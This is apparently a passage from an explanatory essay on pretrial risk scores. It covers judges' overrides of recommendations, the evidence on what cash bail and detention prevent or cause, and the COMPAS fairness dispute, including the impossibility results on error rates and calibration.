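The city's score predicts only whether people will return to court, so it doesn't help a judge who is worried about violence. Judges followed the recommendation in 48 percent of violent felony cases involving assault, but in only 11 percent of those involving firearms or other weapons. An earlier study cited by Goh and colleagues found that people accused of felony weapons offences are more likely than others to come back to court. Concern about danger, which New York law does not accept as a reason, therefore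 explains the 11 percent better than flight risk does. But Goh and colleagues could not tell whether judges had looked at the score, so some judges counted as overriding the recommendation may never have read it.

In *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*, Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues (2024) studied 8,486 people in a large southeastern county that had recently adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Pretrial staff recommended detention for 78 percent of them, and judges detained 39 percent. Judges departed from the recommendation in 47 percent of cases, and in nine out of ten of those cases they released someone whom staff had recommended detaining. In earlier studies of risk tools, the researchers report, overrides were typically harsher than the recommendation.

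Among people whose cases had ended, 17 percent of those judges released against the staff's recommendation were arrested again, compared with 7 percent of those released in line with it. This is weak evidence that the overrides were mistakes. Staff had recommended detention for the riskier people, so that group would have had more arrests however well the judges chose whom to release. Once Bechtel and colleagues adjusted for the risk scores and other facts, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

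Judges in the same court also differ in how often they follow the recommendations. In a study for the research organisation RAND, Anwar and colleagues found that 15 percent of judges followed fewer than 40 percent of the recommendations to release, while 22 percent followed more than 70 percent. Judges who departed from the recommendations often counted a criminal record or a serious charge more heavily against defendants than the score did. RAND used these differences to estimate that if judges followed the recommendations more often, more defendants would be released and racial gaps would narrow, without reducing public safety.

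Pittsburgh Municipal Court assigned cases at random, according to APPR's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2024*, so the compliant and reluctant judges probably had similar defendants. But judges who choose to follow the recommendations may be better at spotting exceptions, so a reluctant judge who began to comply might not get the same results.

### What judges say about the scores

Judges find some risk scores too high and others too low. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts. One described a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, whose long criminal record produced a score she considered far too high. She also thought scores were too low for some defendants because they left out weapons, victims and juvenile records. Esthappan later watched her detain a man with a low score because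 his case involved a high-capacity magazine.

Researchers could test both objections by checking whether older people with long records have fewer new arrests than others with the same score, and whether people in gun cases have more. Without such a check, judges can't tell whether an override reflects experience or is a mistake.

Many judges used the scores selectively. One paid attention only to very high or very low scores. Another found them most useful when there was no time to read the file, which is also when a judge is least able to notice an error in the record. A third admitted citing the score to justify releasing someone whom a victim wanted in jail. When a score conflicted with their decision, judges in the courtrooms Esthappan observed would say "despite" the score and comment briefly on the case.

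Several judges said they feared seeing a person they had released in the news. "That could have been any of us," one said of such stories. Esthappan found no comparable public pressure over needless detention. Interviews show only what judges are willing to tell a researcher, but this account fits the drop in releases after a violent arrest in the mid-Atlantic city. It also fits Albright's view that Kentucky's recommendations made judges more lenient by letting them share the blame.

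### Rules for overrides

A legislature could make the recommendation binding unless the judge finds a strong reason to depart from it. RAND's estimate supports such a presumption where the advice is to release. But in the southeastern county, full compliance would have doubled the share of people detained, from 39 to 78 percent. A binding rule gives great power to whoever draws up the table, and that person can change it later. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes how this happened in American immigration detention. After the government's tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, officers were only slightly more likely than before to override its advice to detain, and supervisors became more likely to overrule the officers who did.

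A one-way presumption avoids much of this danger. Upturn, an advocacy group, argues in its *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information* that scores may help a court release low-risk people quickly but cannot responsibly justify detention. Under a one-way presumption, a judge would need a strong reason to jail someone whose score supports release, but could release anyone else as freely as before. The drawback is that judges would still make bad decisions to release people against the recommendation, and some of those people would commit crimes.

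Requiring written reasons is a milder measure. Judges can satisfy it with a stock phrase, as they did with "despite" the score, and English magistrates seldom gave full reasons for custody or conditions. The requirement may also discourage good overrides. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models a judge who treats the recommendation as a default and is reluctant to depart from it. Extra paperwork adds to that reluctance, even when the judge knows something important. Reasons would be more useful if judges picked them from a list of specific ones, such as "out-of-state address" or "threat to a witness". Researchers could then check which reasons predict misconduct among released people with the same score.

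Goh and colleagues recommend training judges and regularly telling them how well the score predicts. Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges about the characteristics of released defendants who went on to have misconduct. That information alone could backfire, because the weaker judges already overreact to bad news. A judge who hears that three people without a phone missed court also needs to hear how many others without one came back. Neither study tested whether feedback improves decisions.

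A few judges are very good, but courts do not have enough data to identify them reliably and restrict only the other judges' overrides. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city averaged about 600 cases each over more than three years, which was still too few. Restricting only some judges would also mean that two defendants with the same record faced different rules depending on which judge was on duty.

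Some people would let the algorithm decide. The average results in the mid-Atlantic city support this if the only aim is to prevent misconduct at a given release rate. The main argument against it is that someone should be accountable for jailing a person. A defendant can tell a judge that the missed court dates in the file belong to another man, and can appeal if the judge ignores this. But a judge who follows every score without question offers little of that protection, and judges who use the score to shield themselves from criticism are already passing on some of the responsibility.

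Accountability also works badly when judges have to answer only for the people they release. They would have to answer for detention too if a second judge quickly reviewed each decision to order jail or bail despite a recommendation to release. From 2021 to 2023, New York City judges set bail or ordered remand in about 14,000 violent felony cases despite a score-based recommendation of release on recognizance. Reviewing all of them would have required about 13 reviews a day across the five boroughs.

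## Predicting a crime and preventing it

Whether judges follow a risk score or override it, they start by predicting what the person would do if released. A judge could predict this perfectly and still not know whether cash bail or jail would change it. Suppose Paul and Rita are both in court for theft. Paul has a 40 percent chance of a new arrest if released without bail. Cash bail would lower it only to 39 percent, because his mother would pay and he would keep stealing to buy drugs. Rita has a 25 percent chance, which cash bail would lower to 10 percent because she would be putting up her own savings. A risk score ranks Paul above Rita, but a court that could set bail for only one of them would prevent more crime by choosing Rita.

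In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that the people who build and buy such tools mostly check how well the tools predict, and too rarely check whether people's lives improve when officials act on the predictions. They want researchers to treat a score as one part of a policy. They also warn that courts often adopt scores along with other reforms, so it is hard to tell which change reduced a jail population.

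### Four types of defendant

Imai and colleagues, who ran the Utah trial, sort defendants by what would happen under each of two orders. This table uses their labels with invented numbers.

| Type | If released without cash bail | With cash bail | People out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest | 70 |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest | 8 |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest | 2 |
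| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest | 20 |

If the court releases all 100 people, police rearrest 28 of them, the 8 preventable and the 20 hopeless ones. If it sets cash bail for everyone, they rearrest 22, the 2 backlash and the 20 hopeless ones. Bail can lead to new crimes in the backlash group because a man who can't pay might lose his job while in jail and start stealing after he gets out.

Cash bail therefore prevents a net six arrests among 100 people, all of whom have to find the money or stay in jail. That is about 17 bail orders for each net arrest prevented. For 92 of the 100, the order either makes no difference to whether police rearrest them or leads to a rearrest.

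A risk score for this group would give only the 28 percent. The score would be the same for a group of 72 safe and 28 preventable people, where cash bail would prevent every arrest, and for a group of 72 safe and 28 hopeless people, where bail would prevent none.

### Why nobody can see a person's type

A judge gives each person one order, so only one of the two outcomes happens. If police rearrest a released man, he may be preventable or hopeless. If they don't, he may be safe or backlash. Likewise, a woman who is given cash bail and is not rearrested could be safe or preventable.

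A randomized trial of the two orders would not solve this. It would show 28 arrests per 100 people in one group and 22 in the other, a net difference of 6. Those totals fit a population with 6 preventable people per 100 and no backlash, but they also fit one with 28 preventable people and 22 backlash cases. Cash bail would change the outcome for 6% of defendants in the first population and for half in the second.

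Imai and colleagues propose a triage score, which estimates how likely a person is to be of each type. To compare policies without knowing the types, they restrict how a court can assign a loss, a number for how bad an order is. The loss must be the sum of two amounts, one that depends on what happens under that order and another, called regret, that depends on what would have happened under the alternative. A court may, for example, assign a greater loss to bail if the person would not have been arrested after release. It may also assign a greater loss to release if the person would not have been arrested under bail, but it must then add the same amount for every such release, including the release of a safe person. With this restriction, a policy's average loss depends only on the arrest rates under each order, not on how many people are of each type.

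The weights the court chooses can still reverse the answer. For example, it might count a new arrest of a released person as 1 and each cash bail order as 0.1, and leave out regret.

| How the court counts new arrests after cash bail | Cost of releasing all 100 | Cost of bail for all 100 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As nothing | 28 | 10 | Cash bail |
| In full | 28 | 32 | Release |

The first row corresponds to acting on a risk score alone. Imai and colleagues show that this is equivalent to ignoring arrests that happen despite bail, as if bail always prevented them. In the second row, the court also counts the 22 people whom police would rearrest despite bail, and release is the better policy. Cash bail would be better only if one bail order were less than 0.06 times as bad as one arrest.

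If a court had only two possible orders, it could leave out regret and still rank policies the same way by adjusting its ordinary losses. Regret matters more when judges have more options. Utah's judges could release someone, set low bail, set high bail or order detention without bail, which makes 16 possible types instead of four.

The method also requires estimating arrest rates under both orders, though each person received only one. Imai and colleagues assume that among people with the same recorded facts, the judge's choice was unrelated to how they would have behaved under either order. This is more believable in Utah than in most courts, because the researchers had the same paper files as the judges, including the officers' affidavits. The assumption could still be wrong if a judge remembered someone from an earlier case, or if the software that turned the affidavits into numbers lost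 a detail that had worried the judge.

In the Utah data, counting failures after bail sometimes changed the best policy considerably. For missed court dates, with a small allowance for regret, the best simple rule used much less cash bail once missed dates after bail also counted as failures.

So far this is a way of evaluating decisions. Imai and colleagues did not build a triage score that a bail judge could use. According to Harvard Impact Labs' *Triage Scores*, the first field tests will be outside bail. A legal aid office in Philadelphia will test whether such scores can identify child custody cases in which a client needs individual help to succeed, and prosecutors in Norfolk, Virginia, will try using them to decide when to offer a plea bargain.

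### How many people cash bail deters

Griffin and colleagues estimated that the commissioner's bail decision would change the behavior of only about five percent of people arrested in Dane County. These people would miss court or commit a new crime if released on a signature bond, but not if given, for example, a low cash bail. The researchers tentatively suggest this as one reason why showing the score did not reduce crime there.

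Their summary's suggestion that bail "did not deter" misconduct is stronger than the five percent figure supports. About 27 percent of cases in the trial had a new crime, so if the five percent applies to new crime, cash bail for everyone might prevent nearly a fifth of it. But someone who could not pay and stayed in jail would also count as responding to bail, so the money itself may deter fewer than five in 100. The summary also leaves out anyone whose behavior bail makes worse. And because nobody can identify the five, the county would have to set bail for many other people to reach them.

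A change in Philadelphia's bail policy separates the effect of the money from the effect of jail. The city sharply reduced its use of cash bail for some defendants, but the share of people released stayed the same, so the main difference was that fewer of those released had money at stake. Ouss and Stevenson studied the change and found no significant increase in missed court dates or new crime among the people released, according to *The US Pretrial System* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021). Another study in that review, by Gupta and colleagues, found that being assigned cash bail in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh hardly affected whether people came to court, but raised the chance of a new crime by 0.7 percentage points a year. The increase is at least consistent with there being some backlash cases.

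These results come from a few places, and the same sum may matter far more to one person than to another. But the results make it hard to justify cash bail as a way of giving people a reason to behave. It probably affects crime mainly by keeping people in jail when they can't pay.

### What detention prevents and what it causes

Jail prevents people from committing most crimes in the community while they are held, though they can still assault each other or threaten a witness by phone. Whether it reduces crime over a longer period depends on what happens after they are released.

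Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, studied more than 400,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami. Like the studies of New York's judges, theirs compared strict and lenient judges who received cases roughly at random. In an invented example, a strict judge detains 50 of every 100 people and a lenient judge detains 40. Before the cases end, police rearrest 28 of the strict judge's 100 people and 30 of the lenient judge's. The strict judge's group has two fewer rearrests because ten more people were in jail, so detention lowered those ten people's chance of rearrest by 20 percentage points.

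The actual estimates are these.

| Outcome | Effect of detention, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Missed court date | −15.6 |
| New arrest before the case ends | −18.9 |
| New arrest after the case ends | +12.1 |
| Found guilty | +14.0 |
| Formal job three to four years after the bail hearing | −9.4 |

The second and third rows cannot be added to get a net reduction of 6.8 points, because police may rearrest the same person both before and after the case ends. Dobbie and colleagues found no net effect on future crime over the two periods combined. Dobbie and Yang report a similar pattern in New York City felony cases, where later arrests offset part of the early reduction.

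All these estimates describe defendants about whom judges disagree, since people whom every judge would jail or every judge would release contribute nothing to the comparison. Judges disagreed about only some 13 percent of defendants in the Philadelphia and Miami data, and those defendants were much more likely than others to face misdemeanour or nonviolent charges. The results are therefore a good guide to what would happen if judges became slightly more lenient, but a poor guide to what would happen if they released people charged with murder.

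Most of the increase in guilty findings came from guilty pleas. Someone who has spent three weeks in jail on a minor charge can often plead guilty, be sentenced to time served and go home that day, whereas contesting the charge may mean more weeks in jail. Dobbie and colleagues found that pretrial detention had hardly any effect on imprisonment after the case, which fits this explanation.

Such a plea can also raise the person's next risk score. Suppose Hugo, who is 30 and has no record, spends 20 days in jail for shoplifting and then pleads guilty in exchange for time served. If the court records those 20 days as his sentence, he will have three points on the PSA's new-crime scale at his next arrest, one for the conviction and two for the sentence, which give him a score of 3. If he had been released on the first day and the prosecutor had later dropped the charge, his score would be 1.

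Other people stay in jail for months on charges that end without a conviction. In a review of detention requests in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which includes Albuquerque, prosecutors later dropped the charges in 37 percent of the cases where judges had granted detention. The defendants in those dropped cases had spent a median of 120 days in jail, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Research in 2025 Covers Broad Array of System Practices*. Some of them may still have been guilty.

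The loss of work equals about a quarter of the employment rate among released people. It may also explain part of the later offending, because someone who loses a job while in jail has less income and less to lose by offending. In *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention*, Dobbie and Yang (2021) estimate an average loss of about $29,000 in earnings and benefits over a working life, after as little as three days in jail, but caution that the underlying estimates are noisy. Many of the people affected were already poor, and only 32 percent of those detained had held a formal job in the year before their arrest.

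### Newer estimates

Later studies have found less consistent results. Labrecque (2025) examined three jail systems in two states and found that a week or more in pretrial detention raised the odds of missing court or being arrested again by roughly 50 percent, and the odds of conviction by 36 percent. If 20 percent of similar people would otherwise miss court or be arrested again, a 50 percent increase in the odds would raise that share to about 27 percent.

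The newer study's conviction result agrees with the one from Philadelphia and Miami, but its other result seems to contradict the finding there that detention reduced both missed court dates and arrests before the case ended. Length of detention may explain the difference. Someone released after eight days in jail may have lost a job or a home and has months in which to miss a hearing, whereas someone held until the case ends has no chance to miss one. The newer study also relies on statistical adjustment instead of randomly assigned judges. If jail staff or judges held people for reasons missing from the records, some of the increase reflects differences in who stayed in jail rather than an effect of detention.

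A Kentucky programme automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without requiring money bail. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) found that the programme cut the total hours people spent in detention by 43 percent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

California set bail at zero dollars for most misdemeanours and felonies during the pandemic, and the harm was much greater there. *What Happened When California Suspended Bail during COVID*, from the Public Policy Institute of California, estimates that the order raised the chance of rearrest within 30 days by 8.2 percentage points in its first ten weeks. Before the order, 14.6 percent of people were rearrested within 30 days. Felonies drove the increase, and most of it came in the first six days after the original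 arrest.

The California order covered many more serious charges than Kentucky's programme, which probably explains much of the difference. The timing also suggests that even a few days in jail can prevent some offences, perhaps because people who are drunk, high or in the middle of a quarrel calm down. But a 30-day window is too short to show whether jail would have led to more arrests later, as it did in Philadelphia and Miami, so a court that looked only at the first month would overestimate what detention achieves.

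In Bogotá, detention seems to have reduced crime for longer. Jaramillo and Mejía, in *Pretrial Detention and Recidivism in a High-Crime Environment*, also compared people whose cases went by chance to stricter or more lenient judges, using records from 2008 to 2018. Detention lowered the chance of rearrest by 9 percentage points and of new charges by 5.4 points. This is evidence that jail doesn't inevitably cause later offending, though it doesn't refute the American results, because Colombian judges may detain different kinds of people or detain them for longer.

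### Reminders, treatment and supervision

Some measures try to remove the reasons people miss court. The best evidence is for reminders. *Tripping through Hoops* (Emanuel and Ho, 2022) reports a randomized trial with 31,372 people in an unnamed American county. Half received no reminder, which was the court's normal practice. The others got text messages two weeks, one week and one day before their hearing. The messages gave the time and place, the consequences of not coming, and options such as rescheduling or free childcare. Some people could also text questions to court staff.

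The messages reduced missed court dates by 39 percent, from 21 percent of people to about 13 percent. The two versions worked about equally well, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the information in them. In terms of the four types, about eight more people in every 100 came to court because of a text, and the only burden on the other 92 was receiving a few messages. Detention in Philadelphia and Miami reduced missed court dates about twice as much, by nearly 16 percentage points, but it did so by keeping people in jail.

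The comparison is rough, because about 80 percent of the court's cases were traffic cases and the rest were minor. The trial also left out people without a phone number on file and people the court listed as homeless, who may be among the most likely to miss a hearing. But if the effect were even half as large for the people in Kentucky's release programme, texts would more than offset the 3.3-point rise in missed court dates there.

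Reminders do much less to reduce crime. In the more serious cases Emanuel and Ho studied, missing court led to an arrest warrant but caused no increase in new cases or jail bookings. Many people later cleared the warrant through a procedure that let them choose when to come in.

Treatment might prevent crime, at least for someone like Paul, who steals to buy drugs, but the evidence is weaker. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026) describes reforms in New Orleans and in Lucas County, Ohio, that included sending people to treatment instead of jail and giving judges a risk score. Felony reoffending fell from 23 to 6 percent in New Orleans and from 18 to 13 percent in Lucas County. These are before-and-after comparisons, and each place made several changes at once, so treatment might account for all of the decline or none of it. The study also found that people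 who spent longer in jail were more likely to return, but judges tend to hold riskier people longer, which would produce that pattern even if jail had no effect.

Supervision is even harder to assess from arrest records. Judges usually order it for people who worry them, so supervised people can have more new arrests than others even if it helps. We therefore can't tell from the Vera Institute's 36 percent rearrest rate for supervised people in New York whether supervision helped. Frequent check-ins may also make offences easier to detect. A fair test would be to assign supervision at random among people whom judges were willing to release either way, and to count convictions and victims' reports as well as arrests.

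## Why one score cannot satisfy every test of fairness

### The argument over COMPAS

A score's mistakes can fall more heavily on one racial group than on another. In *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica article, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported this pattern in COMPAS, the commercial score that Broward County, Florida, used in pretrial decisions. They compared two people arrested for petty theft. An 18-year-old Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and COMPAS rated her risk 8 out of 10. A 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery had shoplifted some tools, and COMPAS rated his risk 3. Two years later she had no new charges, while he was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

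Two hand-picked cases are weak evidence about a formula, but the reporters also had the records of several thousand people. They treated a score of 5 or more ("flagged" in the table) as a prediction of rearrest. The table gives ProPublica's counts and the rates calculated from them.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
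| Flagged and rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged but rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica bases its case on the two error rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely to have been rated low risk.

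Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, based its reply on the last row. As Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains, the company showed that a flagged person was about equally likely to be rearrested whatever their race. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, made a similar defence using the score's three risk categories. (Lowenkamp had earlier helped to develop the PSA.)

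| COMPAS category | White defendants rearrested | Black defendants rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. That doesn't explain the result, because when the reporters counted only high scores, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk. Another objection was that the makers of COMPAS had designed its rearrest scale for people on probation or parole, not people awaiting trial. This is a better argument against Broward County's use of the scale than against ProPublica's test of it.

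Both sides did their arithmetic correctly, but they applied different tests of fairness. When groups have different base rates, an imperfect score cannot pass both tests. The follow-up mistake that Barenstein found in ProPublica's data also inflated the share of flagged people who were rearrested, but it hardly changed either error rate.

### Why the error rates differ

Chouldechova showed this with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no forecast. In a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, let *T* be the share of future arrestees who are flagged (one minus the false negative rate) and *V* the share of flagged people who are later arrested.

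1. The group has *pN* future arrestees, and *TpN* of them are flagged.
2. Those people make up a share *V* of everyone flagged, so the number of false positives is *TpN* × (1 − *V*) ÷ *V*.
3. The false positive rate is that number divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not be arrested.

The *N* cancels, which leaves:

False positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*) ÷ *V* × *T*

If *V* and *T* are the same in two groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Here are two invented groups of 1,000 people, with *V* at 60 percent and *T* at 75 percent in both.

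| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 20% |
| Future arrestees | 400 | 200 |
| Future arrestees flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 250 |
| False positives | 200 | 100 |
| People who will not be arrested | 600 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 33.3% | 12.5% |

No step in this calculation treats Group A more harshly. Group A has more future arrestees, so more of its members are flagged, and a fixed share of those flags is wrong. It also has fewer people who will not be arrested, so the mistakes affect a larger share of them.

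In Broward County, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If white defendants had had the same *V* and *T* as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27 percent. By this calculation, the difference in base rates accounts for about 17 points of the 21-point gap. Most of the rest arises because COMPAS flagged 72 percent of the Black defendants who were later arrested, but only 52 percent of the white defendants who were.

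At least one of the three quantities has to differ between groups, but a designer can choose which. The identity allows these combinations, among others, for the two invented groups.

| Held equal | Flagged people later arrested (A, B) | Future arrestees flagged (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two columns | 60%, 60% | 75%, 75% | 33.3%, 12.5% |
| First and last | 60%, 60% | 28%, 75% | 12.5%, 12.5% |
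| Last two | 80%, 60% | 75%, 75% | 12.5%, 12.5% |

Each row describes a different forecast, not a different cut-off on one score, and a real county may not have the data to produce all of them. In the second row, the court fails to flag nearly three-quarters of the people in Group A who would go on to be arrested. In the third, flagged people in Group A have an 80 percent chance of arrest and those in Group B have a 60 percent chance, so a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat flagged people differently by group.

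### The conflict without a cut-off

One might hope to escape by giving judges a percentage instead of a flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this doesn't help. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group, so that 30 percent of the people given a 30 percent risk have the outcome, whichever group they belong to.
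- People who will not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who will have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The last two conditions correspond to equal false positive and false negative rates. By the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate *p*, the share of its members who will be arrested. If *x* is the average score among people who will not be arrested and *y* is the average among those who will, then *p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, which rearranges to *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = *x* ÷ (1 − *y*). So if two groups have the same *x* and *y*, they must also have the same base rate. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 0 and *y* is 1.

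Suppose that in both Group A and Group B, the people who will not be arrested have an average score of 20 percent. If the score is calibrated, the people who will be arrested must then average 70 percent in Group A and only 20 percent in Group B. In Group B, future arrestees would therefore have the same average score as everyone else.

Neither exception is much use to a court. Nobody can predict arrests perfectly. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score can meet all three conditions, but a score that tells people apart may not. The researchers also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal.

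### Equal meaning

COMPAS came close to meeting the standard of calibration. When scores are calibrated, a judge who reads "30 percent" doesn't need to know the defendant's race to interpret the number. If the same score meant a 20 percent risk for one group and a 40 percent risk for another, a judge would be wrong to treat defendants with that score alike.

Meeting this standard can require a designer to take sex into account, which many people would prefer not to do. Women are typically less likely than men with similar records to commit a violent crime, so a score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. In ProPublica's data, 47.5 percent of the women rated high risk were rearrested within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of the men. For this reason, some places, such as Wisconsin, use separate tools for men and women (Corbett-Davies and Goel, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*,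 2018). Northpointe also sold a version of its tool for women, but Broward County did not use it.

The objection to calibration is that it is too easy to satisfy. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant while seeming neutral. The official jails anyone with a risk score above 30 percent. Black and white defendants both have a base rate of 20 percent. The official uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20 percent. Every score is correct on average for the people who receive it. If 20 of every 100 Black defendants are in the top group, the official jails those 20 and no white defendants.

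A designer can do the same thing by accident, by leaving out facts that would distinguish people within one group. Outsiders who have only the scores and outcomes cannot rule this out, even if the scores are calibrated. They need to see which facts went into the score and whether other available facts would have improved it. This is hard to do for COMPAS because its formula is secret. Researchers also check calibration against arrests, so any bias in arrest data carries over into the check.

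### Equal error rates

A person who would not have been arrested again has done nothing to deserve a flag, and it seems unjust for the chance of getting one to depend on race. Chouldechova shows how the false positive rate affects punishment. Suppose a flag means 30 days in jail and no flag means release. People who would not have been arrested again spend an average of 10 days in jail if they are in Group A and 3.75 days if they are in Group B. The gap in jail time is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by 30 days.

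Comparing error rates is therefore a good way to measure who bears the mistakes, but a poor test of whether a court used the same standard for everyone, because a group's false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. Suppose police in Group A's neighbourhood start arresting people for trivial offences and bring in another 1,000 people, none of whom will be flagged or arrested again. Group A's false positive rate falls from 200 out of 600 to 200 out of 1,600, or 12.5 percent, the same as Group B's. The 200 people who were wrongly flagged are still in jail, and the rate fell only because police arrested 1,000 more harmless people.

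Error rates can also differ between groups with equal base rates. Suppose one group has 200 people at 20 percent risk, and another has 100 at 5 percent and 100 at 35 percent. A court that flags everyone above 30 percent flags nobody in the first group. In the second, it flags 100 people, including 65 of the 160 who would not be arrested, so the false positive rate is about 41 percent. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem infra-marginality. Error rates average over everyone on one side of the cut-off, whereas unequal treatment would appear as a difference between the groups' cut-offs.

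### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue for a third standard: estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and detain everyone above the same level. They set that level by weighing the crime that detention prevents against the harm it does. If a court considers jailing one person as bad as a fifth of a violent crime, detention is worthwhile only for people with more than a 20 percent chance of committing one. Any other rule that jails the same number of people must release someone riskier than someone it holds, and swapping the two would prevent more crime.

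A single threshold also has a moral appeal, because it treats defendants with the same risk the same way. To equalize false positive rates, a court would generally need different thresholds for different races. It might detain white defendants whose risk is above 10 percent, but Black defendants only if their risk is above 20 percent. A white defendant with a 15 percent risk would then be jailed while a Black defendant with the same risk was released. American courts closely scrutinize government decisions that openly depend on race, so such a rule would probably face a constitutional challenge.

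The drawback of a single threshold is that it can produce large disparities. Using the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated a rule that detained the riskiest 30 percent of defendants. It detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white ones. Among people with no new violent arrest, it detained 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white ones. The researchers' risk model did not use race, but other inputs, such as past arrests, were related to race. Adding race to the model did not improve its ranking of people.

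The basic argument for a single threshold assumes that detention does the same harm to everyone, though jailing a parent with small children may do more harm than jailing someone without dependants. It also assumes that detention would prevent any predicted crime. Paul had a higher risk than Rita, but bail would hardly have changed his behaviour, so setting bail for Rita would have prevented more crime. A threshold based on the crime prevented would therefore be easier to defend than one based on risk, though much harder to apply. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that one threshold is not right in every setting, particularly where decisions have wider effects on a community.

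### The price of equal error rates

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also estimated how much less crime detention would prevent under other standards. They predicted violent rearrest within two years for 3,377 Black and white defendants in the Broward data. For each standard, they looked for the thresholds that would prevent the most crime while detaining 30 percent of defendants. They built the model on 70 percent of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

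| What the court equalizes between races | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people detained | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 7% |
| Share detained among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

Under each rule, the court would detain 300 of 1,000 defendants. If false positive rates had to be equal, about 42 of those 300 would be people whom a single threshold would release, and 42 riskier people would go free in their place. Equalizing the rates would therefore harm some low-risk defendants as well as victims of crime. The 7 percent figure is only a rough guide to what a bail court would face, because it comes from one county and a two-year window, much longer than most pretrial detention lasts.

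Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the harm to public safety from fairness rules is overstated because rearrest is a biased measure of crime. If two groups offend at the same rate but police arrest more of the offenders in one, flagging equal shares of both groups would make a score less accurate at predicting arrests but could make it more accurate at predicting offences. They say a fairness rule that corrects for no more than the bias in the arrest data does not reduce public safety.

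Designers can almost always find several equally accurate models, some with smaller racial gaps than others. A court can therefore reduce the gap without losing accuracy by switching models, until no equally accurate model has a smaller gap.

Their own experiment is less persuasive. They trained an ordinary model on COMPAS data and then adjusted it for fairness. The version meant to give both groups an equal share of low-risk ratings came close to doing so, but only by rating 1,221 of 1,244 people as low risk. These figures come from their published counts of people who were and were not rearrested. The version meant to equalize error rates is more informative.

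| | Ordinary model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged, out of 1,244 | 431 | 219 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 141 | 39 |
| Rearrested but not flagged | 151 | 261 |
| False positive rate, Black people | 27% | 8% |
| False positive rate, everyone else | 10% | 3% |

The total number of mistakes rose only from 292 to 300, and the racial gap in false positive rates shrank from 17 points to 5. But the adjusted model flagged only half as many people. A court could also get fewer false positives and more missed arrests by raising the cut-off for everyone, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the fairness adjustment from the effect of flagging fewer people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the number of detainees fixed.

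The strength of the argument about biased arrests depends on the direction and size of the bias. It is most convincing for drug offences, where police arrest Black people out of proportion to their drug use. But the 7 percent estimate concerns violence, and Fogliato and colleagues found that police were less likely to arrest Black violent offenders than white ones. If that were also true in Broward County, the adjustment would increase the error instead of correcting it. Equalizing error rates is also an imprecise correction, because the designer calculates those rates from the same arrests. The size of the adjustment therefore does not account for how many offences the police missed in each group.

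### What the theorem leaves open

The impossibility results show that a court cannot have every kind of statistical equality at once when base rates differ and forecasts are imperfect, but they do not rule out fairness. A court can still decide which kind of equality matters most for a particular decision. Unequal false positive rates do serious harm if a flag leads to 30 days in jail, but they matter much less if it leads to a text message about a court date, which may even benefit the person flagged.

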